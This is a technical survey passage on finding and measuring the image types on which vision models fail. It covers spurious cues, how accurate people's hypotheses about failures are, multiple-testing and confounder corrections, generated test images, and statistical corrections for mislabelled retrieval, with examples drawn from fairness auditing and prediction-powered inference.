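1. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with a class, such as a road with a fire hydrant. Further prompts remove cues that are part of the object or hard to see.
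2. OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, looks for each cue in every image. An image's score is the highest confidence of any detection, or zero if there is none.
3. For each cue, the program takes the $K$ highest-scoring and $K$ lowest-scoring images. It asks the model under test whether the object is present, using three different wordings.
4. The program subtracts the share of "yes" answers for the low-scoring images from the share for the high-scoring ones, and keeps the cue with the largest gap.

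When all the images contain the object, the gap measures how much the cue helps the model recognise it. Llama 3.2, for example, recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual settings such as a warehouse. When none of the images contain the object, the gap measures how often the cue causes false alarms.

The table shows the average results for recognising 79 types of object in COCO, with $K=100$. The last column gives the largest gap that Hosseini and colleagues got from 16 random rankings of the images.

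| Model under test | Recognised with cue | Recognised without cue | Gap | Largest gap from 16 random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 97% | 86% | 11 points | not given |
| Llama 3.2 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 9 points |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 96% | 80% | 16 points | 8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 68% | 20 points | 11 points |

The random rankings are needed as a baseline because the method reports only the largest of many gaps, which will be well above zero even if no cue has any effect. The reported gaps are probably a little closer to the fair baseline than to the one in the table. If all 32 cues passed the filters, the fair baseline would be the largest gap from 32 random rankings, which would be about a sixth higher than the largest from 16. The COCO gaps are still clearly larger than that. On HardImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong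 cues, the gap for Qwen2-VL was 5.9 points and the random baseline was 5.3, so the cues may have had no effect on that model.

On COCO images that did not contain the object, the models wrongly reported it in 7% to 22% of images with the cue and 0.3% to 4% of those without it. For LLaVA, the strongest cue for reporting a bird that wasn't there was a bird feeder.

The detector seems accurate enough for this purpose. People agreed with it on about 93% of the COCO images they checked and 89% of the ImageNet images. For 20 object-cue pairs, Hosseini and colleagues recalculated the gaps from human labels, and the results had a correlation of 0.99 with the original gaps. The choice of $K$ affects the gap more. A small $K$ compares only the most extreme images and gives a larger gap, which shrinks as $K$ grows and levels off at about 60. This gap is therefore not the same as the error gap for the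 whole slice.

### How often people's hypotheses are correct

Methods such as Domino find groups of images on which a model makes many errors, but a person still has to work out what the images in a group have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested how often people get this right.

The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs of an object, with the detector's errors highlighted. The groups came from Domino, from PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the detector's errors. Like Domino, PlaneSpot looks for clusters with many errors, but it uses the tested model's features and confidence instead of CLIP embeddings. For each group, the participant described one kind of photograph on which the detector seemed to do badly and selected the photographs that fitted the description. Three people saw each of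 the 60 groups, which gave 180 hypotheses.

To test each hypothesis, the researchers searched for matching photographs with CLIP, as described earlier, and confirmed up to 40 matches by hand. The people checking the photographs did not know which method had suggested the hypothesis or whether the detector had failed on them. For 44 hypotheses, there were fewer than 15 matches, too few for a test. The researchers counted each of the other 136 as correct if the detector's accuracy was more than 20 points lower on the matching photographs than on the reference set.

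By this standard, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

Because the reference set itself came from a CLIP search, Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis in two other ways. They first used the whole class as the reference set instead of the top 100 photographs. They then kept that reference set but switched to the new ranking described earlier, which compares the hypothesis with the plain class name. With this ranking, they found enough matches to test 160 hypotheses.

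| Source of the hypothesis | Correct, compared with top 100 | Correct, compared with whole class | Correct, with the new ranking and whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The three sources rank in the same order in every column, which is good evidence that Domino helped people more than looking at random errors did. But the overall share of correct hypotheses ranges from 37% to 68%, so the study gives only a rough idea of how often people are right.

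Many of the individual verdicts are also uncertain. With 40 matching photographs and 100 in the reference set, the standard error of a gap is about 8 points. A hypothesis with a true gap of 10 points would pass the 20-point threshold roughly one time in ten, and one with a true gap of 30 would fail about as often.

In this study, coherence, meaning how well one description fits a whole group, was a poor guide to whether a hypothesis was correct, although researchers have often taken it as a sign that a method works. Participants found that their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs from Domino or PlaneSpot, compared with 9 of the random errors. But for Domino and PlaneSpot, hypotheses that fitted at least 15 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses. The correlation between coherence and correctness was only 0.06. The study had fewer than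 90 hypotheses, too few to rule out a modest link, but a strong one is unlikely.

This makes sense because both methods choose images with many errors. Suppose 200 giraffes stand behind a fence and the detector misses 17% of them, the same rate as for giraffes in general. It misses 34 giraffes behind fences, enough to fill a coherent group of 20 errors. Anyone who sees the group will suspect the fence, even though it doesn't affect the miss rate.

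People often described the same group of images differently. All three participants gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and each gave a different one for 30%. A single group can often suggest two or three concepts, and each needs a test.

### Testing many concepts

Text search makes it easy to try dozens of concepts, and some of them will seem to matter by chance. Suppose an investigator tests 50 concepts that have no link to errors, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

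$$1-0.95^{50}\approx0.92$$

On average there will be 2.5 false findings. If the queries overlap, as "snow", "ice" and "winter street" do, false findings tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of having at least one but doesn't change the average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.001. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there is no link. In the stop-sign example, the p-value for 12 errors in 40 against 10 in 100 is about 0.003. This is convincing if snow was the only concept tested, but not if it was the best of 50.

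The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th one with $0.05\,i/50$. It accepts the last result that falls below its limit, along with all those before it. If 0.003 is the fourth-smallest p-value, its limit is 0.004 and the snow result passes. The procedure keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5% or less, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. This suits a first search whose results will be checked further. Bonferroni is safer for a result that someone will rely on directly.

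With either method, the investigator has to count a test for every query whose errors they looked at. If ten wordings of "snow" showed no gap and the eleventh did, the investigator has run eleven tests.

A permutation test deals with overlapping queries more directly. The investigator shuffles the model's errors among the images of the class, recalculates the gap for all 50 concepts, and records the largest gap. After 1,000 shuffles, the real largest gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds at least 95% of the shuffled ones. Shuffling the errors doesn't change which images each query selects, so the queries overlap exactly as before. The random rankings in SpurLens have a similar purpose. The test takes very little time because it needs no further runs of any model.

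If an investigator picks a concept because its measured gap is large, that measurement is biased upward, and none of these corrections removes the bias. Measuring the gap again on fresh test images, as recommended earlier, removes it and leaves fewer tests to correct for. If the investigator tries 50 concepts on one set of images and tests the three most promising on a new set, only those three tests need correction.

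However, splitting the existing data to get fresh images makes the test much weaker. With 20 snowy photographs and 50 others, the same error rates of 30% and 10% give an interval for the difference of −2 to 42 points, which now includes zero. Collecting new images for the final test is therefore better where possible.

### Separating the concept from what accompanies it

A reliable gap shows that errors are more common when the concept is present, but something else may cause them. A driving system that often misses stop signs in snowy photographs is dangerous in winter whatever the cause, but developers need to know the cause to fix it. If the real problem is darkness, adding snowy photographs taken at midday to the training data may not help.

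A factor that is related to both the concept and the errors is called a confounder. Suppose the investigator divides the photographs from the earlier example by lighting:

| | Signs missed with snow | Signs missed without snow |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 11 of 30 (37%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Daylight | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 90 (7%) |
| All photographs | 12 of 40 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

Within each row, snow makes little difference. The overall gap arises because three quarters of the snowy photographs are dark, compared with a tenth of the others. A matched comparison takes the gap in each lighting condition and weights it by that condition's share of the snowy photographs:

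$$0.75\times(36.7-40.0)+0.25\times(10.0-6.7)\approx-1.7\text{ points}$$

The gap has fallen from 20 points to about −2. But this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −28 to 25, mainly because only 10 of the dark photographs have no snow. Text search can find more of them with a query such as "a photo of a stop sign at night".

Matching can only deal with confounders that someone has thought of and can recognise in the images. It can also hide a real effect. If snow causes errors by covering part of the sign, matching the photographs by how much of the sign is visible would remove the effect the investigator wants to measure.

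### Generating images that change one feature

In principle, image generators can vary the concept and keep everything else the same, but in practice other things often change with it. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of plates in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier recognised the plate in only 2% of them. Almost all the generated plates were empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, so the missing food may at least partly explain the errors.

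To make the pictures more like ImageNet's, they used Textual Inversion, which learns an embedding for a new "word" from example images, so that prompts containing the word produce similar images. Training changes only this embedding, not the generator. After learning a word for ImageNet's plates, they could use it in prompts such as "a photo of a ... in the grass" and get plates with food.

| Generated images | Classifier's accuracy |
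|---|---|
| Plates in the grass, from the ordinary word "plate" | 2% |
| Plates, from the learned word | 90% |
| Plates in the grass, from the learned word | 75% |
| Empty plates, from the learned word | 6% |

Putting the plate on grass lowered accuracy by 15 points, while removing the food lowered it by 84. Vendrow and colleagues then photographed real plates with and without food, both on a table and in the grass, and confirmed that the lack of food was the main problem. Using all four combinations separates the effect of the grass from the effect of the empty plate.

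Searching for existing images can create the same problem. When they searched Bing for a plate with utensils, the results were also almost all empty plates. An investigator who compared these with ordinary ImageNet plates could easily have blamed the utensils for the model's errors.

Generated images need checking, because some lack the object or the intended change. Vendrow and colleagues removed such images automatically using CLIP similarity, and crowdworkers confirmed that this improved the set. However, a CLIP filter probably also removes some unusual views, so the remaining images may be easier than real ones. The method also generates a new image for each prompt instead of editing an existing one, so features other than the one in the prompt can change too.

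### PromptAttack: generating rare combinations

Generated images are particularly useful for testing combinations of conditions that are rare in a dataset. PromptAttack, Metzen and colleagues' method, starts with a list of conditions and their possible values, much like the operational design domains described earlier. It inserts each combination into a prompt, generates a set of images, and ranks the combinations by how badly the classifier performs on their images.

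The method can use combinatorial testing to select a manageable subset of combinations. Nine conditions with two values each give 512 combinations, but six well-chosen ones include every possible pair of values at least once. However, the test may miss a failure that needs three particular values together.

In one experiment, researchers generated images of minivans in different settings. The classifiers recognised most of the minivans in a baseline setting, but VGG16 often mistook them for snowploughs in some settings, and ResNet50 often mistook them for police vans in others. Because the models failed in different settings, at least some of the errors were not simply due to bad images.

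The generator can leave out the requested conditions, draw the wrong kind of object, or produce something implausible. To keep a few bad images from dominating the result, Metzen and colleagues rank the combinations by median loss instead of mean loss, where the loss is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. But the median can also hide real failures. If a classifier is confidently wrong on 40% of the images and confidently right on the rest, the median loss is close to zero.

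### Confirming generated failures with real photographs

A failure found with generated images, even a convincing one, may not occur in real photographs. Text search can help check whether it does. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) used text search in *DiG-IN* to confirm failures of a CLIP model acting as an ImageNet classifier.

They began with a picture from Stable Diffusion for a class such as "wooden spoon". They then adjusted the generator's inputs, including its random starting noise and the embedding of the prompt, to maximise

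$$p_{\text{CLIP}}(y\mid x)-p_{\text{other}}(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ is the class, and the other model is a classifier trained on ImageNet. The result is an image that CLIP confidently assigns to the class and the other model does not. Nobody has to describe the failure in advance, so the method can find concepts that would not be on anyone's list.

The images showed that CLIP often responded to parts of a class name. It classified a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon", a waffle as a "waffle iron", a stone arch bridge as a "steel arch bridge", and a bar in outer space as a "space bar". Augustin and colleagues described each failure in words and used CLIP embeddings to search LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for real examples.

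| CLIP's wrong answer | Text query | Real images found |
|---|---|---|
| Steel arch bridge | "an image of an arch bridge" | Many that confirmed the failure |
| Wooden spoon | "an image of a spoon on a wooden table" | Many that confirmed the failure |
| Waffle iron | "an image of a waffle" | Mixed, because the other classifier made the same mistake on some waffles |
| Space bar | "an image of a bar in space" | Only a few that fitted the description |

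These images show that the failures can happen on images the generator didn't make, but not how often. The search may also have favoured failures, because both the search tool and the classifier were CLIP models. An image that scores very high for "arch bridge" is likely to score high for "steel arch bridge" too.

The bridge failure has better support because ImageNet has a separate class for viaducts, which includes stone arch bridges. CLIP misclassified 14% of the viaducts in the validation set as steel arch bridges. This figure does not depend on a text search or a generated image, but each class has only 50 validation images, so the true rate could be from about 7% to 26%.

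Augustin and colleagues also edited some of the misclassified photographs until CLIP classified them correctly, changing the bridge but keeping the background as similar as possible. The edits mainly altered the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP was using the shape to tell the two classes apart and relying little on whether the bridge was made of stone or steel.

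## How mislabelled images distort the measured error rate

A person can check every image retrieved for one concept, but can hardly do so for all 162 single values and pairs of values that nine two-valued attributes produce. If nobody removes the wrong images, the measured error rate covers both images that show the concept and images that don't. An investigator who knows roughly how accurate the retrieval was can partly correct for this.

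### The observed rate as a mixture

Suppose a classifier for recognising people fails on 40% of the people in hats and 5% of the others. Suppose also that 56% of the photographs returned by a query for hats show a hat, which was CLIP's precision in CelebA, and that 99% of the photographs the query leaves out show no hat.

Let $p$ be the precision and $q$ the share of the unretrieved images that do not show the concept. If the true error rates are $E_{\text{with}}$ and $E_{\text{without}}$, the observed rates on the retrieved set and on the rest of the dataset are

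$$E_{\text{ret}}=p\,E_{\text{with}}+(1-p)\,E_{\text{without}}$$

$$E_{\text{rest}}=(1-q)\,E_{\text{with}}+q\,E_{\text{without}}$$

In the example, the retrieved set has an error rate of 0.56 × 0.40 + 0.44 × 0.05, or 24.6%. The rest has an error rate of 0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.35%. The observed gap is therefore about 19 percentage points, while the true gap is 35.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

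$$E_{\text{ret}}-E_{\text{rest}}=(p+q-1)\,(E_{\text{with}}-E_{\text{without}})$$

The factor $p+q-1$ is the share of retrieved images that show the concept minus the share of unretrieved images that do. Here it is 0.56 − 0.01 = 0.55, so the measured gap is 55% of the true gap.

### Undoing the mixture

In their 2025 study, Gannamaneni and colleagues solved the two equations for the error rate on the slice:

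$$E_{\text{with}}=\frac{q\,E_{\text{ret}}-(1-p)\,E_{\text{rest}}}{p+q-1}$$

With the observed rates from the example, this is (0.99 × 0.246 − 0.44 × 0.0535) / 0.55, which gives back the true 40%.

The correction uses the two observed error rates, which come from the whole dataset, and $p$ and $q$, which a person can estimate from a small random sample of each part. Small samples make the corrected rate uncertain, though. If someone checks 60 retrieved images, the 95% interval for a precision of 56% runs from about 43% to 69%. With the other three numbers fixed, the corrected error rate could range from 33% to 51%. This is still more informative than the observed 25%, which is too low for any precision in that interval.

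Because $p$ and $q$ depend on prevalence, their values from one dataset do not apply to another in which hats are more or less common. An investigator who knows the new prevalence can recalculate $p$ and $q$ from the recall and the rejection rate.

### Why a small denominator is dangerous

If $p+q-1$ is zero, the concept is equally common in the retrieved set and in the rest. Both parts then have the same error rate however large the true gap is, so no formula can recover it. If $p+q-1$ is just above zero, the observed gap is much smaller than the true one, and dividing by $p+q-1$ to correct it magnifies any measurement error.

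CLIP's search for pale skin comes close to this. In the 2023 measurements on CelebA, about 7% of the retrieved faces had pale skin, compared with 1.6% of the faces not retrieved. The denominator is about 0.06, so a mistake of one percentage point in the observed gap shifts the corrected gap by about 17 points.

The same problem affects a much older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. The correction divides by the test's recall plus its rejection rate, minus one. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) applies this correction to AI systems that grade answers, and found that small errors in the inputs became large ones even when the denominator was 0.44.

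Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore discard any slice whose denominator is close to zero. This rule removed the slice of people with hats and pale skin, a false result that had topped their uncorrected CelebA ranking. The denominator for a combination of two attributes is the product of their separate denominators, so CLIP's poor recognition of pale skin made the result unusable even though it recognised hats fairly well. Discarding the slice is not evidence that the classifier handles pale people in hats well, because the labels are too unreliable to tell.

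### When both models struggle with the same images

The correction assumes that the retrieval model's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's errors. Among people in hats, and separately among people without hats, the classifier must fail as often on the images the query retrieved as on those it didn't.

Either condition can fail. Let $\delta_{\text{with}}$ be the error rate on the missed images of the concept minus the rate on the retrieved ones. Let $\delta_{\text{without}}$ be the error rate on the wrongly retrieved images minus the rate on the other images without the concept. If $r$ is the recall and $F$ is the result of the simple correction, the exact error rate is

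$$E_{\text{with}}=F+\left(\frac{pq}{p+q-1}-r\right)\delta_{\text{with}}-\frac{(1-p)\,q}{p+q-1}\,\delta_{\text{without}}$$

Darkness and occlusion can easily make $\delta_{\text{with}}$ positive, because they hide the hat from the retrieval model and the person from the classifier. Suppose the query finds 74% of the hats. The classifier fails on 30% of the people wearing these hats and 68% of the people whose hats the query missed, so its overall error rate on people with hats is still 40%. The observed rate on the retrieved set falls to 19%, and the correction raises it only to 30%. This is too low because the retrieved set leaves out the people with missed hats, on whom the classifier fails more often.

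Hard false positives have the opposite effect. Suppose the classifier fails on 20% of the wrongly retrieved people, perhaps because they wear hoods or headscarves that also confuse it. If everything else is as in the first example, the observed rate is 31%, and the corrected rate is 52% because the formula attributes the extra errors to hats.

In this example the two terms have coefficients of 0.27 and 0.79, so a given difference in difficulty distorts the measured error rate about three times as much among the false positives as among the missed hats. Checking the retrieved images by hand removes the false positives, and so removes the second term. The first term remains, which is one reason to also sample images from further down the ranking.

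Gannamaneni and colleagues found signs of such dependence in their experiments. They left both terms out of their calculations because estimating them takes a lot of human labelling, especially for combinations of attributes.

### A test with artificial labels

A simulation tested the correction under ideal conditions, using a table of 200,000 imaginary images with nine yes-or-no attributes. Four of the attributes were rare, applying to about 5% of the images. Errors were more common for some attributes than for others. The simulation then generated imperfect labels at three levels of quality, with 100 runs at each level.

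| Label quality | How often a positive label was right | How often a negative label was right |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80–100% | 80–100% |
| Medium | 40–60% | 40–70% |
| Bad | 10–40% | 30–60% |

With good labels, the observed and corrected error rates both matched the truth, and searching either found almost exactly the right weak slices. With medium and bad labels, the gaps in the observed rates were much too small, while those in the corrected rates were about right or too large. About 30 of the 162 possible slices were truly weak. When the labels were bad, searching the observed rates found only a few of these. Merging the results of both searches recovered most of them, along with some false alarms.

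The bad labels are less of a challenge to the formula than they seem. Their two percentages never add up to more than 100%, so images with an attribute were never more likely to get the label than images without it, and were often less likely. A formula that uses the labels' error rates can correct for this by reversing them. CLIP's labels for real pedestrians were never reversed in this way. The artificial mistakes were also random, so the independence assumption held by design. The test confirms that the algebra works, but it can't show how well the assumption fits real images.

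### Hats in CelebA

CelebA is a better test because it has true labels for comparison. The table shows the seven highest-ranked slices for the person classifier described earlier, a vision transformer (ViT). All seven involve hats.

| People in hats who are... | Observed error rate | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
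| Young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Without glasses | 33% | 54% | 45% |
| Without a goatee | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| Not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

The observed rate is too low in every row, and the corrected rate is too high in all but one. On average, the correction narrows the gap to the true rate from 16 points to 10. It removes most of the gap for women but widens it for people who are not smiling.

Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than underestimating it. This makes sense when deciding what to investigate next, but it makes less sense when deciding whether a system is good enough to use or which of two weaknesses to repair first.

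Hard false positives probably explain much of the overestimation. CLIP labelled 15,501 people as wearing a hat and not being bald, and the ViT failed on 32% of them, or about 4,960. According to the true labels, the dataset contains only 9,795 such people, and the ViT failed on 44% of them, or about 4,310. At least 650 of the errors in the retrieved set must therefore come from people outside the slice.

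If CLIP found every person in the slice, the ViT's error rate on the wrongly retrieved people is 11%, about three times its rate for everyone outside the slice (3.6%). If CLIP missed some of the slice, the rate is higher, unless the ViT did unusually badly on the hats that CLIP found. The published figures don't show what the wrongly retrieved photographs have in common, but one of the ViT's most frequent wrong answers was "pompadour", so large hairstyles may have caused errors in both models.

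Women in hats are the exception because a second error works in the opposite direction. For combinations of attributes, the method multiplies the results for the single attributes instead of checking a new sample of images. This assumes that CLIP recognises hats equally well on women and men. The method estimated that the dataset contains 4,435 women in hats, but it actually contains 2,947. CLIP retrieved 7,393 images, so its precision for this combination was at most 40%. By the same calculation, its precision could be as high as 63% for people in hats who are not bald. Overestimating the precision makes the correction too small, which partly offset the effect of the hard false positives and, for women in hats, outweighed it.

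The correction mattered more for estimating the slices' error rates than for ranking them. Before the correction, the seven slices already ranked second to eighth, behind only the false result about pale skin.

### Pedestrians on roads and railways

The other experiments concern pedestrians in the street scenes of BDD100K and Cityscapes and the railway scenes of RailSem19. As in their 2023 study, Gannamaneni and colleagues cropped each pedestrian and removed the small ones, so the results apply mainly to people near the camera. Neither CLIP nor a person can reliably judge age or clothing in a pixelated crop, and size would have dominated the search for other weaknesses. The independence assumption is also more plausible without small pedestrians, which are difficult for both models.

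People then checked 60 crops per attribute. Gender was easy, with a precision of at least 84% in every dataset. Some of the labels behind the reported weaknesses were much worse:

| Dataset | Label | Precision | Precision of the opposite label | Recall | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Not blurry | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Cityscapes | Dark skin | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
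| RailSem19 | Dark skin | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| RailSem19 | Young | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.39 |

These are the slices with the highest corrected error rates:

| Dataset | Overall error rate | Worst slice | Pedestrians | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 5.7% | Occluded, not blurry | 319 | 22.1% |
| Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% |
| RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 173 | 100% |

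The BDD100K result is doubtful. All five of the reported slices include the label "not blurry", and it would be odd for a detector to do worse on sharp pedestrians than on blurry ones. Occlusion could well be a real weakness, because that label comes from the dataset itself. But for "not blurry" alone, the correction divides an observed gap of about 2 points by 0.19, which raises it to more than 10. Only 60 crops were checked for each label, so the 95% interval for that denominator runs from about 0.02 to 0.36.

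All five Cityscapes slices include dark skin. The denominator is larger, and the result matters because a vehicle that overlooks dark-skinned pedestrians would be dangerous and unfair. However, 45% of the people CLIP labelled as dark-skinned were not. Many Cityscapes scenes are rather grey, and if CLIP tended to give this label to people in shadow, the false positives would be hard cases for the model. The correction would then attribute errors to skin colour that are partly due to lighting. Comparing error rates on crops that people have labelled for both skin colour and lighting would help to separate the two.

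The RailSem19 model failed on 64.4% of all pedestrians, so the error rate for any slice could be at most 35.6 points higher. The corrected error rate of exactly 100% reported for young people with dark skin appears to have been capped. The appendix lists this slice's error rate as 46.0 points above the overall rate, which would make it 110%. The differences listed for the other four slices all imply the same overall rate of 64.4%.

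An error rate above 100% is impossible, so the inputs or the assumptions must be wrong. The two denominators multiply to 0.18, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any sampling error. The labels may also be related to the errors, or to each other. The young may still be a weak group, since the corrected rate for them alone is 87%, but the 100% figure should not count as a measurement.

### The same problem in fairness research

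Lenders in the United States have a similar difficulty. They must show that they do not discriminate by race, but they are often not allowed to ask applicants their race, so analysts infer it from surnames and addresses. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when this gives the wrong measure of racial disparity.

In one of their examples, a lender approves everyone from a rich neighbourhood and nobody from an equally large poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and group B makes up the rest. The lender therefore approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B finds a gap of 100 points.

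Mislabelling has widened the gap here because the neighbourhood determines both the inferred group and the decision, so every mislabelled person has the outcome typical of the group they were wrongly assigned to. Mistakes unrelated to the decision would have narrowed the gap, and applying the correction for such mistakes makes the estimate worse. With $p$ and $q$ both 0.7, it gives an approval rate of 0.7 / 0.4, or 175%, for group A. A shared cause like this is one way a corrected rate can exceed 100%, as it did for RailSem19.

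Chen, Kallus and colleagues found bias in the same direction in about 17 million real mortgage applications with known race. Inferring race from the neighbourhood overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Lowering the threshold for assigning someone to a group reduced the bias, but only because two larger biases happened to cancel.

They also tested a way to avoid hard labels altogether. It weights each case by the probability $P_i$ that it belongs to the group. For images, with $e_i$ equal to 1 if the model is wrong on image $i$ and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

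$$\hat E=\frac{\sum_i P_i\,e_i}{\sum_i P_i}$$

This estimate is correct if, among images with the same probability, those with the concept have the same error rate as those without it. If the concept itself causes errors, this condition fails and the estimate is too low. In the hat example, giving each retrieved image a probability of 56% and every other image 1% yields an error rate of about 20%, which is even further from the true 40% than the simple observed rate. In the mortgage data, this method understated the gaps. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a comparison on small-business loan applications that is consistent with this. Weighting by probabilities from names and addresses gave an approval gap of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 when the probabilities came from images.

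In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi and Beutel (2021) found that a more accurate classifier for a missing attribute did not always give a better estimate of another model's bias. For a text search, a slightly less accurate retrieval model could therefore be the better choice if its mistakes have less in common with those of the model under test.

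### Corrections that need no human labels

An investigator can estimate the accuracy of several retrieval models from how often they agree. For a yes-or-no concept, three models can give eight combinations of answers. The shares of these combinations must add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence of the concept, and a recall and a rejection rate for each model. If the models make their mistakes independently, the investigator can solve for all seven without anyone looking at an image.

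Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) use this idea to measure fairness in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*. They estimate labelling accuracy separately for each output of the model under test, so in principle they can allow for labelling mistakes that depend on that output. They tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, using three models that guess race from names with about 69% accuracy. Without correction, the measured disparity between groups was wrong by 41% to 51% of its true value. The error was 11% to 31% with the better version of their correction, which used a single estimate of labelling accuracy for all outputs because the separate estimates were too unreliable.

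They also tested the correction on CelebA, with gender as the missing attribute. When they added enough noise to reduce a gender classifier's accuracy to 58%, the version with separate estimates lowered the error from 78% to 20%. With less noise, one version raised the error from 7% to 21%. The noise was artificial, and they generated the second and third sets of labels from the first, so the mistakes were more independent than those of real models would be.

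Retrieval models with independent errors are hard to find. CLIP and its successors learned from similar web captions, and all of them have trouble with small objects. If three encoders miss the same hats, their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are. Zhu and colleagues recommend using models trained on different data, and pairing CLIP with a detector or a multimodal language model may work better than pairing it with another encoder of the same type.

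An investigator who doubts independence can at least calculate how much the estimate would change without it. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) proposes a sensitivity analysis for disparities between groups with uncertain membership, and the equation with the two $\delta$ terms allows a similar analysis here. In the hat example, the simple correction gives an error rate of 40%. If the missed hats have an error rate 20 points higher than the retrieved ones, the corrected rate becomes 45%. If the false positives have an error rate 10 points higher than other hatless images, it becomes 32%. Both are far above the 5% for people without hats, so the conclusion that hats are a weakness would hold in either case.

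### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Human labels on a random sample make the independence assumption unnecessary. The general method, prediction-powered inference, uses machine labels for the whole dataset and a small human-labelled sample to measure how far the machine labels distort the result. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the confidence interval from uncorrected machine labels missed the true value.

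Most of this research assumes that the uncertain label is the outcome, such as whether an answer is correct. In a text search, the investigator knows whether the model under test was wrong on each image and is unsure only whether the image shows the concept. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, cover this case. Applied to an error gap $G$, their basic estimator is

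$$\hat G=G_{\text{machine}}^{\text{unlabelled}}+\left(G_{\text{human}}^{\text{sample}}-G_{\text{machine}}^{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Suppose CLIP's labels give a gap of 19 points on 96,000 unchecked photographs, and people label a random sample of another 4,000. On this sample, the gap is 33 points with the human labels and 18 with CLIP's. CLIP's labels therefore understate the gap by 15 points, and the combined estimate is 19 + 15, or 34 points.

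This works even if CLIP misses the darkest photographs or retrieves difficult ones by mistake. Both problems affect CLIP's gap in the same way on the sample and on the other photographs, so the subtraction removes them on average. The method also doesn't divide by a quantity that can approach zero. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor machine labels make the method less efficient but not invalid.

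An adjustable weight $\omega$ determines how much the machine labels count:

$$\hat G=G_{\text{human}}^{\text{sample}}+\omega\left(G_{\text{machine}}^{\text{unlabelled}}-G_{\text{machine}}^{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Setting $\omega=1$ gives the basic estimator, and setting $\omega=0$ gives one that does not use the machine labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the same weighting to averages and notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight. With a well-chosen weight, the estimate is at least as precise in large samples as one based on the human labels alone.

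The gain depends on the quality of the machine labels. If 3.6% of the photographs show hats, the sample of 4,000 contains about 144. The error rate for hats estimated from these alone has a standard error of about 4.1 points. Adding CLIP's labels, which have 56% precision and 74% recall, with the best weight reduces it to about 2.8 points. Achieving the same reduction without them would take about twice as many human labels.

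To calculate a confidence interval, Kluger and colleagues draw many random samples from the data with replacement and repeat the whole estimate on each. They tested this in seven experiments, with 500 simulations of each. One experiment used the incomes of 200,227 Californians. Each simulation included 6,000 people, treated disability as known for only about 1,000 of them, and used a model's predictions for the rest. Across the experiments, the 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time or slightly more, and they were narrower than intervals based on the human labels alone. Treating the predictions as correct sometimes gave results that were wrong by a third or more.

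When a concept is rare, most of the labelling effort in a simple random sample goes to images without it. In the example, 96% of the 4,000 photographs show no hat. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) similarly notes that audits using only labelled data give very uncertain estimates for small groups. Kluger and colleagues provide versions of their method for weighted and stratified samples, so an investigator can label more images from the top of the ranking and weight them accordingly. But the guarantees apply to large samples, and a sample with only five or ten images of the concept is too small to rely on them.

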